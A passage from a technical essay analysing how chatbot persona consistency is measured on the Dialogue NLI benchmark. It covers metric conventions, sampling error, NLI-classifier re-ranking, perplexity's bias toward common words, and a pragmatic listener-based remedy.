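On Haves, with gold replies no longer also counted as entailing, the memory network chose the gold reply 30.2% of the time, an entailing candidate 25.0%, a contradicting one 32.5% and a random one 12.3%. So when it missed the gold reply, it chose a contradicting candidate somewhat more often than an entailing one. If Haves has 268 dialogues, that is 87 contradicting choices against 67 entailing ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The published Entail@1 of 55.2% includes the gold replies, so comparing it with the Contradict@1 of 32.5% makes the network seem to strongly prefer agreeing with its persona. Beyond finding the gold reply, the network showed no sign of avoiding contradictions on Haves.

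The two conventions also distort comparisons between papers. BlenderBot 3's Entail@1 of 29.5% becomes 56.1% when counted the same way as the memory network's 55.2% on Haves, so most of the apparent gap came from the counting. The two figures still aren't strictly comparable, because the pooled set also includes Likes and Attributes.

Mixing the sets matters because they differ so much. The memory network had its lowest Hits@1 on Likes, where it chose the gold reply only 16.9% of the time. But it chose another entailing reply in 61.0% of the Likes dialogues, presumably because there are many interchangeable ways to say one loves country music. Its contradictions were concentrated in Haves, so someone who looked only at Hits@1 would have tried to fix the wrong set.

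### Sampling error

A score from 542 dialogues is an estimate of how the chatbot would do on many more dialogues of the same kind. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the score as a proportion. For a score of 20%, this gives $\sqrt{0.2\times 0.8/542}=0.017$, or 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far, to 3.4 points either way. The margin is 4.2 points for a score near 50% and 1.8 for one near 5%.

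Scores on a single set are much less precise. If Attributes has 88 dialogues, the memory network's Contradict@1 of 8.0% corresponds to seven of them, and the 5.7% that Welleck and colleagues report after re-ranking corresponds to five.

Even the margin of 3.4 points is probably too small. The formula assumes that the dialogues are independent, but they aren't. In the ConvAI2 version of the data, Kim and colleagues count 1,000 validation conversations but only 100 personas, so many of the 542 items must share a persona. Items about the same fact may also share candidates. A chatbot that can't handle "i don't have a dog" will fail on several items at once.

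Sampling error also doesn't account for tuning. Kim and colleagues chose the settings of their method by its Hits@1 on Dialogue NLI. They list five, six and three possible values for three settings, which makes 90 combinations if they tried them all. The evaluation set has no separate part for tuning, so they probably chose the settings on the same dialogues they report results for. The best of 90 noisy results is likely to be partly lucky, so the Hits@1 of their modified chatbots may be a little too high. The unmodified chatbots had none of these settings to tune.

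### Comparing two chatbots on the same dialogues

Suppose chatbot A ranks a contradicting reply first in 120 of the 542 dialogues (22.1%) and chatbot B does so in 100 (18.5%). A standard test for two independent samples gives $z=1.5$ and a p-value of 0.13. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time, so most researchers wouldn't call it significant.

But the samples aren't independent, because both chatbots ranked the same lists. Some lists are hard for any chatbot, perhaps because a contradicting candidate suits the conversation well or is mislabelled. A test that assumes independent samples treats this variation in difficulty as if it could have favoured A or B, when it affected both.

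A paired test removes it by ignoring the dialogues on which A and B had the same outcome. Let $b$ be the number of dialogues in which only A chose a contradiction and $c$ the number in which only B did. If the chatbots are equally good, each of these dialogues is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the usual one for this situation, uses

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

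The difference $b-c$ is always 20 in this example. The result depends on how often the two chatbots fail together:

| Both contradict | Only A | Only B | $z$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 98 | 78 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 85 | 35 | 15 | 2.8 | 0.005 |

The first row is roughly what we would expect if the failures of A and B were unrelated, and there the paired test agrees with the independent one. Two versions of the same chatbot will usually be closer to the last row, where the same gap of 20 dialogues is strong evidence that B is better.

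Shea and Yu compared chatbots on the 542 dialogues using tests that treat the samples as independent. Such tests are conservative when comparing versions of one chatbot, so the largest drop in contradictions, from 166 dialogues to 108, isn't in doubt. However, the tests may have missed smaller improvements. Readers can't run a paired test from the published percentages, because it needs each chatbot's choice on every dialogue.

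### What a label leaves out

Welleck and colleagues print one item from the Likes set with the memory network's scores. It illustrates how much information is lost by counting only the label of the top choice. The persona works in retail, loves country music and drives an economical SUV. The chatbot has asked about the new Taylor Swift song, and its partner has answered that they have heard nothing better in 100 years on earth.

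The network's top two candidates, with scores of 0.261 and 0.203, both express a dislike of country music. A lower-ranked reply, "i really like country . do you have any pets?", scores 0.149 and changes the subject. The next one, at 0.142, continues the conversation by asking about the partner's favourite kind of music and saying that the speaker's own is country. As Welleck and colleagues calculate Entail@1, either reply would count equally towards it, because both express the right fact.

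Entailing candidates come from other conversations, so they must often fit the current one poorly. Of the three scores, a model earns credit for fit only on Hits@1, because the human speaker wrote the gold reply for this conversation.

Each label also covers only one fact. This persona works in retail, but "I'm a nurse, and country music gets me through my shifts" would still be eligible as an entailing candidate if its triple were (i, like_music, country). A chatbot that ranked this message first would raise its Entail@1 even though the message contradicts its persona. The lists don't show how often this happens. Long messages are most likely to cause it, because they have more room for a second fact.

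The scores at $k=1$ also don't reflect how close the runner-up was. In the printed item, the best reply in favour of country scored well below the two against it, but the dialogue would have counted as the same failure if that reply had lost by 0.001. This makes the scores unstable for a chatbot that rates two candidates almost equally, because a tiny change in training can turn a contradiction into an entailment. Contradict@2 would at least distinguish a list with one contradiction in its top two from a list with two.

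Finally, every item comes from a turn where the human speaker mentioned a persona fact. As Shea and Yu point out, a neutral reply is sometimes the best one, but in this test a gold or entailing reply should always rank highest. The test therefore cannot penalise a chatbot that mentions its persona facts at every opportunity.

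## Re-ranking replies with an NLI classifier

Welleck and colleagues also used Dialogue NLI to train classifiers that help a chatbot avoid contradicting its persona. A classifier compares each candidate reply with each persona sentence, and replies that seem to contradict the persona move down the chatbot's ranking. Hits@1, Entail@1 and Contradict@1 measure how well this re-ranking works.

### The penalty

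The chatbot first scores the candidates as usual. Call the highest score $s_1$, the second highest $s_2$, and so on. For candidate $i$ and persona sentence $j$, the classifier outputs a label and a confidence $c_{i,j}$, which is the probability it gives to that label. With 31 candidates and a persona of four sentences, it has to process 124 pairs. Each candidate then gets a contradiction score $d_i$:

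$$d_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the classifier finds no contradiction} \\ \max\limits_{j \,:\, \text{contradiction}} c_{i,j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So $d_i$ is the highest confidence among the pairs that the classifier labels as contradictions. The candidate's new score is

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,d_i$$

and the program sorts the candidates again. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ leaves the ranking unchanged. The difference $s_1-s_k$ expresses the penalty in the chatbot's own units, so the same settings can work for chatbots whose scores have different scales. (If a chatbot ranks by perplexity, the sign has to change, since lower is better.)

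Welleck and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ and $k=10$. Suppose the top candidate scores 0.26, the tenth scores 0.10, and the classifier predicts with confidence 1.0 that the top candidate contradicts the persona. The penalty is $1\times(0.26-0.10)\times 1.0=0.16$, which lowers the top candidate's score to 0.10, level with the tenth candidate's. The second candidate then becomes the chatbot's reply. If the classifier's confidence were 0.5, the penalty would be 0.08 and the top candidate would score 0.18, which might still be the highest score.

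With these settings, the penalty can't push the top candidate below the tenth candidate's original score. Each list has exactly ten contradicting candidates. If a chatbot ranked all ten at the top, which should be rare, a contradiction would stay in first place even with a perfect classifier.

The formula also doesn't reward agreement with the persona, so a contradiction can be replaced by a reply that neither contradicts the persona nor expresses it. In the country-music item from the Likes set, the classifier labels the memory network's two highest-scoring replies, both against country, as contradictions, and the formula lowers their scores. The highest remaining score is 0.185, for "do you like country music?", so by the formula this question moves into first place, ahead of the replies in which the speaker does like country.

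Welleck and colleagues applied the penalty only to contradictions of the persona. They suggest that future work could filter out contradictions of earlier replies in the same way.

### How accurate the classifiers were

Welleck and colleagues tried two kinds of neural classifier. InferSent turns each sentence separately into a list of numbers, then compares the two lists. ESIM computes a score for every pair of words across the two sentences, so it can match "dog" in one with "pets" in the other. The table gives their accuracy in percent on the full test set and on Test Gold, the part whose labels annotators confirmed.

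| Classifier | Test | Test Gold |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.20 | 92.45 |
| InferSent | 85.68 | 89.96 |
| InferSent, shown only the second sentence | 57.19 | 51.52 |
| InferSent, trained on photo captions | 46.36 | 47.03 |
| Always the most common label | 34.54 | 34.96 |

ESIM did best, and Welleck and colleagues used it for re-ranking. Larger language models improved on it only slightly. *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (2020) reports 93.60% on Test Gold for a classifier based on BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text.

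The classifier that sees only the second sentence (the hypothesis) tests whether labels can be predicted without comparing the two sentences. Nobody can tell whether "i like to play chess" contradicts another sentence without reading that other sentence, so any accuracy above about 35% has to come from clues in how the dataset was made. The classifier scores 51.52%, so Dialogue NLI has such clues, but they are weaker than in SNLI, the photo-caption dataset of Bowman and colleagues, where the same test gives 69%. ESIM's 92.45% must come largely from comparing the two sentences.

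The classifier trained on SNLI did worse than the one given only one sentence from each pair. Welleck and colleagues attribute this to the difference between SNLI's captions and chat. The definition of a contradiction may also have contributed, since the Dialogue NLI program labels it a contradiction for someone to be both a lawyer and a doctor.

Newer classifiers also do poorly without training on Dialogue NLI. *Q²* (2021) reports 67.42% on Test Gold for one of them, on an easier task that treats neutral pairs as contradictions. Always answering "contradiction" would have scored 65.0% on that task, because 8,049 of the 12,376 pairs are neutral or contradicting. The main method in *Q²* turns a reply into questions and checks whether the persona sentence supports the same answers. It scored 74.49%, still far below what training on the dataset achieves. A developer who wants a re-ranker to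 do well on this test therefore practically has to train it on Dialogue NLI.

### What re-ranking did to the scores

Re-ranking improved all three of the memory network's scores on all three evaluation sets. The first three rows of the table give the published percentages before and after re-ranking. The last two rows are calculated from these percentages, based on the inference that the published Entail@1 includes the gold reply.

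| | Haves | Likes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits@1 | 30.2 → 37.3 | 16.9 → 18.7 | 35.2 → 36.4 |
| Entail@1 | 55.2 → 74.6 | 77.9 → 90.6 | 87.5 → 88.6 |
| Contradict@1 | 32.5 → 8.96 | 17.6 → 4.1 | 8.0 → 5.7 |
| Entailing, without the gold reply | 25.0 → 37.3 | 61.0 → 71.9 | 52.3 → 52.2 |
| Random | 12.3 → 16.4 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 4.5 → 5.7 |

Contradict@1 fell by far the most on the Haves set. If that set has 268 dialogues, re-ranking cut the network's contradicting first choices from 87 to 24. Its first choices now included 19 more gold replies, 33 more non-gold entailing replies and 11 more random ones. Even without the gold replies, it chose entailing candidates about four times as often as contradicting ones.

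The changes on Attributes are too small to mean much. With 88 dialogues, the fall from 8.0% to 5.7% is a difference of two dialogues, and the rise in Hits@1 is a difference of one. On Likes, the rise in Hits@1 is a difference of five dialogues out of 267.

Kim and colleagues attached a classifier to TransferTransfo, Blender and ControlSeq2Seq, three chatbots that compose their replies word by word. ControlSeq2Seq is a network trained on Twitter conversations and then on Persona-Chat. The table shows the results with the classifier, in percent. The last column is 100 minus the other three scores, which is the share of neutral first choices if Kim and colleagues counted the gold reply separately.

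| Chatbot with classifier | Hits@1 | Entail@1 | Contradict@1 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 12.7 | 48.2 | 8.1 | 31.0 |
| TransferTransfo | 17.2 | 44.4 | 9.8 | 28.6 |
| Blender | 24.9 | 44.7 | 6.0 | 24.4 |

TransferTransfo's Contradict@1 had been 46.5% without the classifier, so the classifier removed nearly four fifths of its contradictions. But its neutral choices, which Contradict@1 does not count, rose from 16.0% to 28.6%. Roughly a third of the avoided contradictions became neutral replies, and only a sixth became gold replies, because the penalty treats a neutral candidate the same as one that agrees with the persona.

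A re-ranker can reward agreement instead. In *SimOAP* (2023), the chatbot writes many replies to the same message. A quick comparison of vocabulary removes the replies that don't fit the conversation, and an NLI classifier then selects the one that the persona most probably entails. This should produce fewer irrelevant replies, but it may also make the chatbot mention persona details, such as owning a dog, too often.

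### Did the classifier just learn the labelling rules?

Programs using the same kind of rules labelled both ESIM's training pairs and the candidates. ESIM could therefore lower Contradict@1 by learning the rules' definition of a contradiction, even where people would disagree with it. For example, a classifier trained on mislabelled messages like the one about "just 2 cats" may learn to penalise such messages when the persona has cats. If one of them were a candidate, the chatbot would score better for avoiding it, even though it is a good reply.

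The published accuracies show that the classifiers learned labels that people reject. At least two of the three annotators disagreed with the program's label on 4,124 of the 16,500 test pairs, and these pairs were rejected. ESIM's accuracy of 88.20% on the full test set means that it matched the program on about 14,553 pairs. About 11,442 of those matches are in Test Gold, where its accuracy was 92.45%, so the other 3,111 must be among the rejected pairs. ESIM therefore gave the program's label on about 75% of the rejected pairs.

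The figure of 92.45% covers only Test Gold, which leaves out the rejected pairs. Over the full test set, ESIM could have agreed with a majority of the annotators on at most about 75% of pairs.

By the same calculation, the classifier given only the second sentence matched the program on 74% of the rejected pairs, compared with 52% of the confirmed ones. It can't have been detecting conflicts between two sentences, since it had only one. Perhaps some persona sentences with overly broad triples appear repeatedly under the same wrong label, so a classifier can learn the label from the sentence alone.

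One answer to this objection is that Hits@1 also rose. A person wrote the gold reply during a real conversation, so the program's rules didn't determine its content. If ESIM had penalised candidates for reasons unrelated to their quality, it should have lowered the rank of gold replies too.

This rebuttal has some force, but less than it seems. Removing wrong answers from a multiple-choice question raises the score of anyone who sometimes picks them, whatever the reason for removing them. The gold reply never has a contradicting label, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise the program's contradictions would still raise Hits@1. The gain on Haves is no larger than this effect alone would produce. Re-ranking put a gold reply in place of only about 30% of the contradictions it removed, whereas 45% of the network's non-contradicting first choices were gold replies before re-ranking.

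The rules also helped to select the gold replies, whose triples had to match a persona sentence, so a classifier that had learned only the rules wouldn't penalise most of them. The rise in Hits@1 shows that ESIM doesn't penalise replies indiscriminately, but it can't show whether ESIM recognises contradictions as people do.

Kim and colleagues' own method uses no NLI labels. It makes a chatbot prefer words that would help a listener guess which persona it has. With it, TransferTransfo scored 18.8% on Hits@1, slightly above the 17.2% it got with the classifier. But its Contradict@1 was 19.7%, about twice the classifier's 9.8%. The classifier's advantage appears only in the score that uses the program's labels. The classifier may simply be better at finding contradictions, since it was trained to find them, and Kim and colleagues tuned their method for Hits@1. But we would also expect this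 pattern if some of the classifier's advantage came from learning the rules.

It's unlikely that all 63 candidates that re-ranking removed on Haves were contradictions that people would recognise. If the annotators' 66% confirmation rate for relation-swap contradictions also holds for these candidates, about 40 of them were, which would still be a large improvement. Welleck and colleagues also tested the re-ranked network more directly by having people chat with it.

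Evaluation is much more circular when the classifier that picks the replies also grades them. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) measured the difference in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which crowdworkers had deliberately contradicted something said earlier, then used it to re-rank replies from an early version of BlenderBot. The table shows the percentage of replies judged contradictory. The rates are high because half of the test conversations came from places where the chatbot had contradicted itself before.

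| How the chatbot produced candidates | Judge | Without re-ranking | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The same classifier | 29.0 | 1.1 |
| Random sampling | People | 31.8 | 25.6 |
| Beam search (keeping the likeliest replies) | The same classifier | 38.1 | 22.7 |
| Beam search (keeping the likeliest replies) | People | 38.3 | 32.0 |

With random sampling, re-ranking reduced contradictions by 96% according to the classifier, but by about 19% according to people. The two had agreed closely before re-ranking. The classifier was a reasonable judge until it was used to choose the replies, because the replies that remain include those whose contradictions it misses. Nie and colleagues call the 1.1% figure over-optimistic for this reason.

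Contradict@1 avoids the most serious part of this problem because its labels are fixed and don't depend on ESIM's predictions. A contradicting candidate that ESIM misses still counts as a contradiction. However, the rules behind ESIM's training data still overlap with the rules behind the test.

Using a second classifier as the judge doesn't remove that overlap if both learned from the same data. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, trained a chatbot with rewards from a BERT classifier. They considered it unfair to evaluate the chatbot with that classifier, so they used another, DIIN, as a third-party judge. But both classifiers were trained on Dialogue NLI, so they may make the same mistakes.

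Research on machine translation suggests that this problem is serious. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a system write 20 translations of each sentence and used an automatic quality metric to help choose one. When the metric was COMET, a neural network, the COMET score for English to Chinese rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while a simpler measure of overlap with a human translation fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Choosing translations this way also inflated scores on other metrics that correlate with COMET. Pombal and colleagues conclude that judging with a closely related metric can be as misleading as judging with the metric used to choose the translations.

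In more recent persona research, *MoCoRP* (Lee, Choi and Lee, 2025) also uses one classifier, trained on Dialogue NLI, both to guide a chatbot's training and to score the consistency of its replies. In one version, the consistency score rose from 15.04 to 15.96. Hits@1 on the ConvAI2 data, whose gold replies were not selected by triple, rose from 90.45% to 90.68%.

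## Why chatbots that rank by likelihood choose contradictions

A classifier can lower the rank of contradictory replies without showing why a chatbot ranked them first. The chatbots that Kim and colleagues tested rank replies by perplexity, so the cause must be the probabilities that the chatbots give to words.

The tester gives the chatbot the persona, the conversation and each of the 31 candidates in turn, as if the chatbot were writing that candidate itself. The candidate with the lowest perplexity counts as the chatbot's choice.

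The persona can affect the result only by changing the probabilities of the words. The chatbot never compares two candidates or checks a candidate against the persona.

### Three chatbots from 2019 and 2020

Kim and colleagues reported these scores, in percent. The remainder is the share of neutral first choices, if Entail@1 leaves out the gold reply.

| Chatbot | Hits@1 | Entail@1 | Contradict@1 | Remainder |
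|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 7.9 | 27.9 | 46.3 | 17.9 |
| TransferTransfo | 11.1 | 26.4 | 46.5 | 16.0 |
| Blender | 18.8 | 27.3 | 42.4 | 11.5 |

All three chatbots contradicted the persona more often than random choice would (32.3%), though no more often than guessing among the on-topic replies would (47.6%). But they chose contradicting candidates 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as entailing ones, whereas guessing would favour neither. TransferTransfo chose a contradicting candidate in 252 dialogues and an entailing one in 143. That gap is more than five standard errors from what we'd expect if it chose between the two kinds at random. The dialogues aren't fully independent, so this overstates the certainty somewhat, but the gap is in the same direction for all three chatbots.

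So there are two things to explain. The chatbots failed to avoid contradictions, and they also seem to have preferred them.

### What the winning contradictions looked like

Kim and colleagues picked out the words that conflicted with the persona in the contradictions that ranked first. These words had an average perplexity of 106.7, while their counterparts in the gold replies averaged 280.1. (For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability, so 100 means a probability of 1%.) A chatbot that used its persona properly should assign a higher probability to the persona's own words. The researchers conclude that the chatbots behave more like plain language models than like models conditioned on a persona.

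They also used ROUGE-L and SPICE to measure how closely each kind of reply resembles the persona. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and SPICE compares the texts' meaning.

| Reply | ROUGE-L | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 14.6 | 10.6 |
| Highest-ranked entailing candidate | 14.5 | 7.1 |
| Contradiction ranked first | 15.9 | 6.6 |

The contradictions share slightly more wording with the persona than the entailing candidates do, and slightly less meaning. This is weak evidence that the chatbots rank familiar phrases higher, because the ROUGE-L gap is only 1.3 points, with no reported margin of error, and the SPICE scores of the two groups are almost the same.

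The comparison of 106.7 with 280.1 has a different problem, selection bias. The sample includes a contradiction only if it had the lowest perplexity of all 31 candidates. Whatever the reason it ranked first, its words will therefore tend to look likely, and those of the gold reply ranked below it will tend to look unlikely. Comparing all the contradicting candidates with all the gold replies would have avoided this.

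One example comes with a perplexity for every token. The persona is a blonde girl with short hair.

| Gold reply | I | have | really | short | hair | and | it | is | blonde |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.87 | 51.42 | 201.45 | 1.78 | 1.30 | 2.81 | 45.25 | 2.19 | 461.60 |

| Contradiction | What | color | is | your | hair | ? | Mine | is | brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
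| Perplexity | 60.89 | 103.11 | 1.99 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 3.57 | 1.03 | 17.25 |

The colour didn't decide the ranking, even though "brown" is about 27 times as likely as "blonde" here, which looks like a failure to read the persona. The geometric means of the two rows are 12.1 for the gold reply and 4.6 for the contradiction. If the chatbot had been certain of "blonde", the gold reply would still have lost, with a perplexity of 6.1, because "have", "really" and "it" were all hard to predict. With the gold reply's probabilities unchanged, it would have won only if the chatbot had given "brown" a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

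The two colours aren't in comparable positions either. After "What color is your hair? Mine is", almost any sensible next word is a colour, but "I have really short hair and it is" could also continue with "curly" or "easy to wash". A fairer test of whether the chatbot uses the persona would put both colours at the end of the same sentence.

### Common words and unusual facts

A simpler explanation for this example is that people write "brown" more often than "blonde", so a language model may give "brown" a higher probability whatever the persona is. Contradict@1 would then measure a mixture of consistency and word frequency.

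Some of the best evidence that ranking by perplexity favors replies that are likely in general comes from a test with hardly any contradictions. On ConvAI2's lists, where the 19 wrong replies are random, TransferTransfo ranks the gold reply first about 80% of the time when it uses a component trained to pick out gold replies. When Kim and colleagues had it rank the candidates by perplexity instead, the gold reply came first only 16.2% of the time. Insensitivity to contradiction can't explain that failure. Presumably the gold reply often ranked below short, ordinary messages that would be likely in almost any conversation.

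A pair of examples shows frequency and consistency pulling against each other. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, gave a chatbot a statement about liking or disliking running and measured the perplexity of two possible continuations:

| The speaker has said | "I love running." | "I despise running." |
|---|---|---|
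| they do not like running | 25.5 (contradiction) | 29.9 |
| they do like running | 26.2 | 42.8 (contradiction) |

"I love running" ranks first in both rows, so in the first row the chatbot picks the contradiction. The perplexity of "despise" was 17% higher than that of "love" when "despise" agreed with the speaker, and 63% higher when it didn't. The chatbot's scores did partly reflect the speaker's tastes, but "love" still ranked first because it is a more common word. This is only one hand-picked example.

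Likelihood-trained chatbots are known to overuse common words. Li and colleagues took the most frequent words, which account for 40% of what people write in these conversations, and found that they made up 49.1% of what their chatbot wrote. When the same chatbot drew each word at random according to its probabilities, the share was 39.4%. The probabilities were therefore about right on average, and the excess came from favouring the most likely option. Ranking by perplexity also favours the most likely option.

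Frequency alone can't explain why contradictions beat entailing candidates so often, because much of its effect should cancel out. It favours the contradiction when the persona is blonde, but the agreeing reply when the persona has brown hair. One possible further reason is that people who invent a character choose unusual facts, so the alternatives are usually more common. Another is that the contradicting candidates may express several different facts, while the ten entailing ones all express the same fact. A more varied set has a better chance of including an exceptionally likely reply. We can't confirm either explanation from the published scores.

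### Subtracting the probability without the persona

One way to separate the two effects is to score each candidate twice, with and without the persona. For a reply $r$ of $m$ tokens, persona $P$ and conversation $h$, the difference is

$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\log p(r \mid P, h) - \log p(r \mid h)\Big]$$

A common word has a high probability in both terms, so its frequency cancels out. The score then measures how much the persona raised or lowered the probability of the reply.

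Suppose the persona is blonde, the partner has asked about hair, and two candidates differ only in their last word. Here are invented probabilities for that word from two chatbots:

| | "brown", without persona | "brown", with persona | "blonde", without persona | "blonde", with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chatbot B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Both chatbots rank "brown" first, so both are scored as choosing a contradiction. Chatbot A has ignored the persona, so its log-probabilities do not change. For chatbot B, the log-probability of "brown" falls by 0.47 and that of "blonde" rises by 1.39. B has used the persona a good deal, but "brown" was so much more likely without it that it still ranks first.

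B's contradiction still matters because, in a live conversation, B would be more likely to claim brown hair than blonde, and its partner would see the same inconsistency. The ordinary score is closer to how the chatbot behaves, and the difference helps explain why it behaves that way.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied the same difficulty in multiple-choice questions. One question asks what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which means nearly the same but isn't on the list. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong but common option like "Puddle" can get a higher probability, an effect the researchers call surface form competition. The same problem affects chat replies,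 because people can word one fact in many ways and only a few of those wordings are among the 31 candidates.

Their correction, which resembles the difference above, divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:". On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. At every model size, it was the best method or tied for best on most of the 16 tests.

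But on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right continuation of a text, the correction lowered the same model's accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging the log-probabilities over tokens gave 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong continuations are odd on their own, so the correction removes useful information. They also suggest that averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, already corrects for some of the frequency effect, because rarer phrases tend to break into more tokens.

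In the persona version, both terms would include the conversation, so subtracting one from the other would mostly cancel out a reply's fit to the conversation along with its commonness. A candidate that states an irrelevant persona fact could then rank first. We expect this version to raise Entail@1, but not necessarily Hits@1. Subtracting also wouldn't fully remove the effect of shared wording, since a persona that includes "blonde" probably raises the probability of "I used to be blonde" too.

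An even simpler control is to run the whole test without the persona. If TransferTransfo's Contradict@1 stayed near 46.5%, that would mean the persona has little effect on its choices. Kim and colleagues don't report such a run, but their remedy closely resembles the subtraction.

### An imaginary listener

The remedy adapts the Rational Speech Acts framework, a model from cognitive science in which a speaker chooses words by imagining how a listener would interpret them. Here the imagined listener guesses which of three personas the speaker has. One is the chatbot's real persona, and the other two are distractors from other conversations.

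Let $S_0(u_t \mid i)$ be the probability that the unmodified chatbot gives to token $u_t$ when it has persona $i$. (Every term also depends on the conversation and the earlier tokens of the reply, which are left out here.) The listener's belief that the speaker has persona $i$ after that token is

$$L_0(i \mid u_t) = \frac{S_0(u_t \mid i)^{\beta}\, p_t(i)}{\sum_{i'} S_0(u_t \mid i')^{\beta}\, p_t(i')}$$

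where $p_t(i)$ is the belief before the token. It starts at one third for each persona, and the result at each token becomes the starting belief for the next. The modified chatbot then chooses tokens according to

$$S_1(u_t \mid i) \propto L_0(i \mid u_t)^{\alpha}\; S_0(u_t \mid i)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the newest token relative to what the listener has already inferred. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the listener's guess affects the chatbot's output, and setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original chatbot.

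In the invented example, chatbot B's real persona is blonde, and with it the chatbot gives "brown" a probability of 0.25 and "blonde" 0.20. We can add two distractor personas. With one that has brown hair, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.03. With one that doesn't mention hair, they are 0.40 and 0.05. If $\beta=1$ and the listener starts with equal belief in all three personas, hearing "brown" lowers its belief in the real one to 0.25/(0.25+0.60+0.40), or 20%. Hearing "blonde" raises it to 0.20/(0.20+0.03+0.05), or 71%.

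| $\alpha$ | Odds of "blonde" against "brown" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 8 | about 21,000 to 1 |

With $\beta=1$, the formula is a form of the subtraction described above. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log S_1(u_t \mid i) = (1+\alpha)\log S_0(u_t \mid i) - \alpha \log \bar S(u_t) + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar S(u_t)$ is the average probability of the token over the three personas, weighted by the listener's current beliefs. This average stands in for the probability without a persona. Because the first term has the larger weight, some credit for being likely in the conversation survives, which pure subtraction would mostly remove.

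On the 31-candidate test, Kim and colleagues used $\alpha=8$ and $\beta=1$. They first tried random distractors, then trained a memory network to choose distractors like those that had most improved Hits@1 on the training dialogues. The table shows Contradict@1 in percent.

| Chatbot | Unmodified | Listener, random distractors | Listener, learned distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 46.3 | 34.0 | 24.5 |
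| TransferTransfo | 46.5 | 29.7 | 19.7 |
| Blender | 42.4 | 30.6 | 19.6 |

For TransferTransfo with learned distractors, Entail@1 rose from 26.4% to 45.8% and Hits@1 from 11.1% to 18.8%, while the share of neutral replies barely changed, from 16.0% to 15.7%. Overall, replies that agree with the persona replaced the avoided contradictions. This makes sense because the listener gives more weight to words that point to the persona, and neutral replies don't point to it. Adding an NLI classifier instead had replaced about a third of the avoided contradictions with neutral replies.

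These results are better evidence about the cause than the comparison of word perplexities is. The listener's inferences come only from the chatbot's word probabilities. If a chatbot gave each word the same probability under every persona, as chatbot A does with and without one, no word would help the listener tell personas apart, and the ranking wouldn't change. Kim and colleagues did not retrain the chatbots, so the information that removed more than half of TransferTransfo's contradictions must already have been in its probabilities. The learned distractors needed extra training, but random ones also reduced its contradictions by more than a third. The researchers call the chatbots "highly insensitive" to contradiction, which seems too strong, because the persona affected their probabilities, though too weakly to decide a ranking by raw perplexity.

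The listener can also use the earlier replies in the conversation instead of the persona sentences. With this version of the listener, Blender's Hits@1 rose from 18.8% to 32.7%, compared with 22.5% for the ordinary listener. Contradict@1 fell from 42.4% to 26.4%, but Entail@1 barely changed. Perhaps the listener now favoured replies that belong to this particular conversation, and only the gold reply among the 31 candidates does.

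A high $\alpha$ makes replies worse when the chatbot writes them itself. One persona in the paper is a construction worker who has five cats and enjoys building houses. With $\alpha=0$, the chatbot says it's a construction worker and then that it's going to be a vet. With $\alpha=2$, it says twice that it works in construction. With $\alpha=8$, it says it builds houses for its cats, and with $\alpha=10$ it produces an ungrammatical jumble of persona words.

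For replies the chatbot writes itself, Kim and colleagues therefore used $\alpha=2$. The fall from 46.5% to 19.7% was measured at a setting four times as strong, so it doesn't measure how much the listener reduces contradictions in those replies. Even at $\alpha=2$, TransferTransfo's perplexity on the gold replies in Persona-Chat rose from 17.6 to 19.1.

Shea and Yu object that the listener slows a chatbot down, because the chatbot must compute every token's probability under several personas. They add that the listener requires the chatbot to always choose the most likely token, which makes replies less varied.

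### Training chatbots to find contradictions unlikely

The listener uses what a chatbot has already learned, but the chatbot can instead be taught more. Ordinary training only shows a chatbot what people said, so Li and colleagues added examples of what it should not say. They used entailing and neutral pairs from Dialogue NLI as good examples of one statement following another, and contradicting pairs as bad examples.

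For a good continuation $y$ after text $x$, the chatbot minimises the usual loss, which falls as the probability of each token rises. For a bad continuation $y^-$, it minimises the unlikelihood loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \log\big(1 - p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big)$$

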